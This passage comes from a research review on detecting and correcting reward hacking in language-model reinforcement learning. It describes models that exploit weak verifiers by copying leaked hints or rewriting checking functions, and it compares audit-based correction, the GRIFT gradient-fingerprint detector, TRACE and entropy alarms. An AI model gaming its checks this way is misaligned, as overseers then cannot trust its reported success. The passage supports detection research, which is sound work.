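Moya and colleagues used audits to correct training as well as to detect exploits. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

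The correction lowers the probability of the exploits that the audits find, after removing the part of this adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either a solution or an exploit, so at a fixed acceptance rate, any probability that exploits lose goes to solutions. After training, 97.2% of responses were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a random quarter were audited.

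These results come from a small synthetic task with one kind of exploit and perfect labels. Auditing a random quarter of responses was enough because the exploits were all similar. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every exploit the model might produce, and Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

#### Gradient fingerprints and activation scores

A few labels can go a long way if exploits resemble one another inside the model. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, built a detector called GRIFT on this idea. It works on a batch of responses:

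1. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to write it, using small add-on weights in five of the model's layers.
2. A fixed random projection compresses the gradient into a short vector, the fingerprint.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups.
4. An expert inspects the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacks.
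5. Every other response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

Gradients are part of the training record, so Proposition 4.2 applies to everything before the inspection. Clustering can separate two kinds of response without revealing which kind is cheating. Inspecting 32 responses shows which, assuming that responses with similar fingerprints are alike in correctness. In the experiments, a strong language model acted as the expert without knowing the loophole beforehand.

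The researchers tested GRIFT on math and coding problems whose prompts leaked the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions whose answers a model could guess. To label the math and coding responses, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They classified a response as honest if it stayed correct and as relying on the leak if it became wrong.

The reported F1 scores combine the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. GRIFT scored about 80% on both logic and code. TRACE, which cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether it can already answer, scored about 60% on both. A language model that read the full reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code. On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant at about step 20. In those early steps, TRACE reached at most 53% and the reasoning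 monitor 43%.

F1 scores depend on how common hacking is. If half the responses are hacks, flagging every response gives an F1 of 67%, so a detector that scores 60% can be worse than flagging everything. GRIFT's score also drops once more than 90% of responses are hacks, because its clustering favours groups of similar size. GRIFT is therefore better at finding an exploit that is spreading than one that has locked in.

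Nobody appears to have tried it, but the same procedure could use each response's entropy instead of its gradient, which would take much less compute. Inspecting 16 responses from the low-entropy group and 16 from the high-entropy group would show which group, if either, contained the exploits.

Other detectors also depend on outside examples. Wu and Tang's activation score needed pairs of sentences about shortcuts, and the PRIME study needed a collection of known exploits.

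The measures in the next table come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Detector | Information from outside the training record | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alarm | None, unless labelled runs set the threshold | No published detection or false-alarm rate for hacking |
| Hidden tests | More test cases | Flagged two of five hacks and four honest solutions |
| GPT-5 as judge | The judge's knowledge of programming | One false alarm and no known miss on clear problems |
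| Audits of a quarter of accepted responses | Correctness labels | 95.2% correct after corrected training, against 2.2% without |
| GRIFT | Inspection of 32 responses | F1 of about 80% on logic and code |
| TRACE | The assumption that cheating takes little reasoning | F1 of about 60% on logic and code |
| Activation score | Sentence pairs about shortcuts | Ranked a hack above an honest response about 97% of the time |

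### A fair test of entropy

To test this fairly, researchers would train the same model many times with the loophole open and many times with it closed, and would choose the alarm before looking at the results. They would need to compare runs that exploit the loophole with both ordinary runs and unusually successful ones, because an exploit can resemble either.

| Group | Loophole | Problems | What it shows |
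|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | Open | Hard | How entropy changes when the model can hack |
| Repaired | Closed | The same hard problems | How entropy changes in ordinary training |
| Fast learner | Closed | Easier, so that reward climbs about as far as in the exploitable group | How entropy changes when reward rises honestly |

Without the fast learners, an alarm that only detects rising reward could appear to detect hacking. All three groups need the same clipping thresholds, number format and updates per batch, because each changes entropy on its own.

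Each exploitable run should be paired with a run that has the same random seed and prompt order but with the loophole fixed. If the fix changes only how exploits are graded, the two runs receive identical rewards until the grader first accepts an exploit. By the same reasoning as in the proof, their entropy curves must match until then, apart from small numerical differences between GPU computations. Entropy therefore cannot reveal an open loophole before the model has earned reward from it. At best, it can detect the exploit while it spreads, or show that some seeds are more prone to hacking than others. The test should report these two results separately.

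Testing many alarms makes it likely that one will appear to work by chance. Three ways of averaging entropy, five thresholds and four window lengths give 60 possible alarms. If none of them works and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 95% chance that at least one will look significant. The researchers should pick one alarm using a few pilot runs, publish it, and test it on new seeds.

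Entropy also has to improve predictions of hacking on new seeds when added to a model that already uses the training step, the reward, and the hack rate estimated from 60 audited responses at each check. The model should predict the hack rate measured by a complete check that training never uses. Runs in the exploitable group that never hack should count as clean.

The number of runs needed depends on how good the alarm has to be. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% false-alarm rate would take about 200 runs in each group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Wong and colleagues report 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, so those 400 runs would take 3,200 to 4,800 GPU-hours to confirm a signal that barely changes the estimate. If the false-alarm rate were 22.5%, 20 runs in each group would be enough to tell it clearly from the detection rate. Sixty runs across the three groups would take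 480 to 720 GPU-hours.

The last step is to apply the alarm, with its threshold unchanged, to a different exploit. The two exploits in the *Countdown-Code* puzzles would make this a hard test, because rewriting the checking function should lower entropy more than changing the target does. An engineer could set the threshold using the rewritten function, then check whether the alarm detects a changed target.
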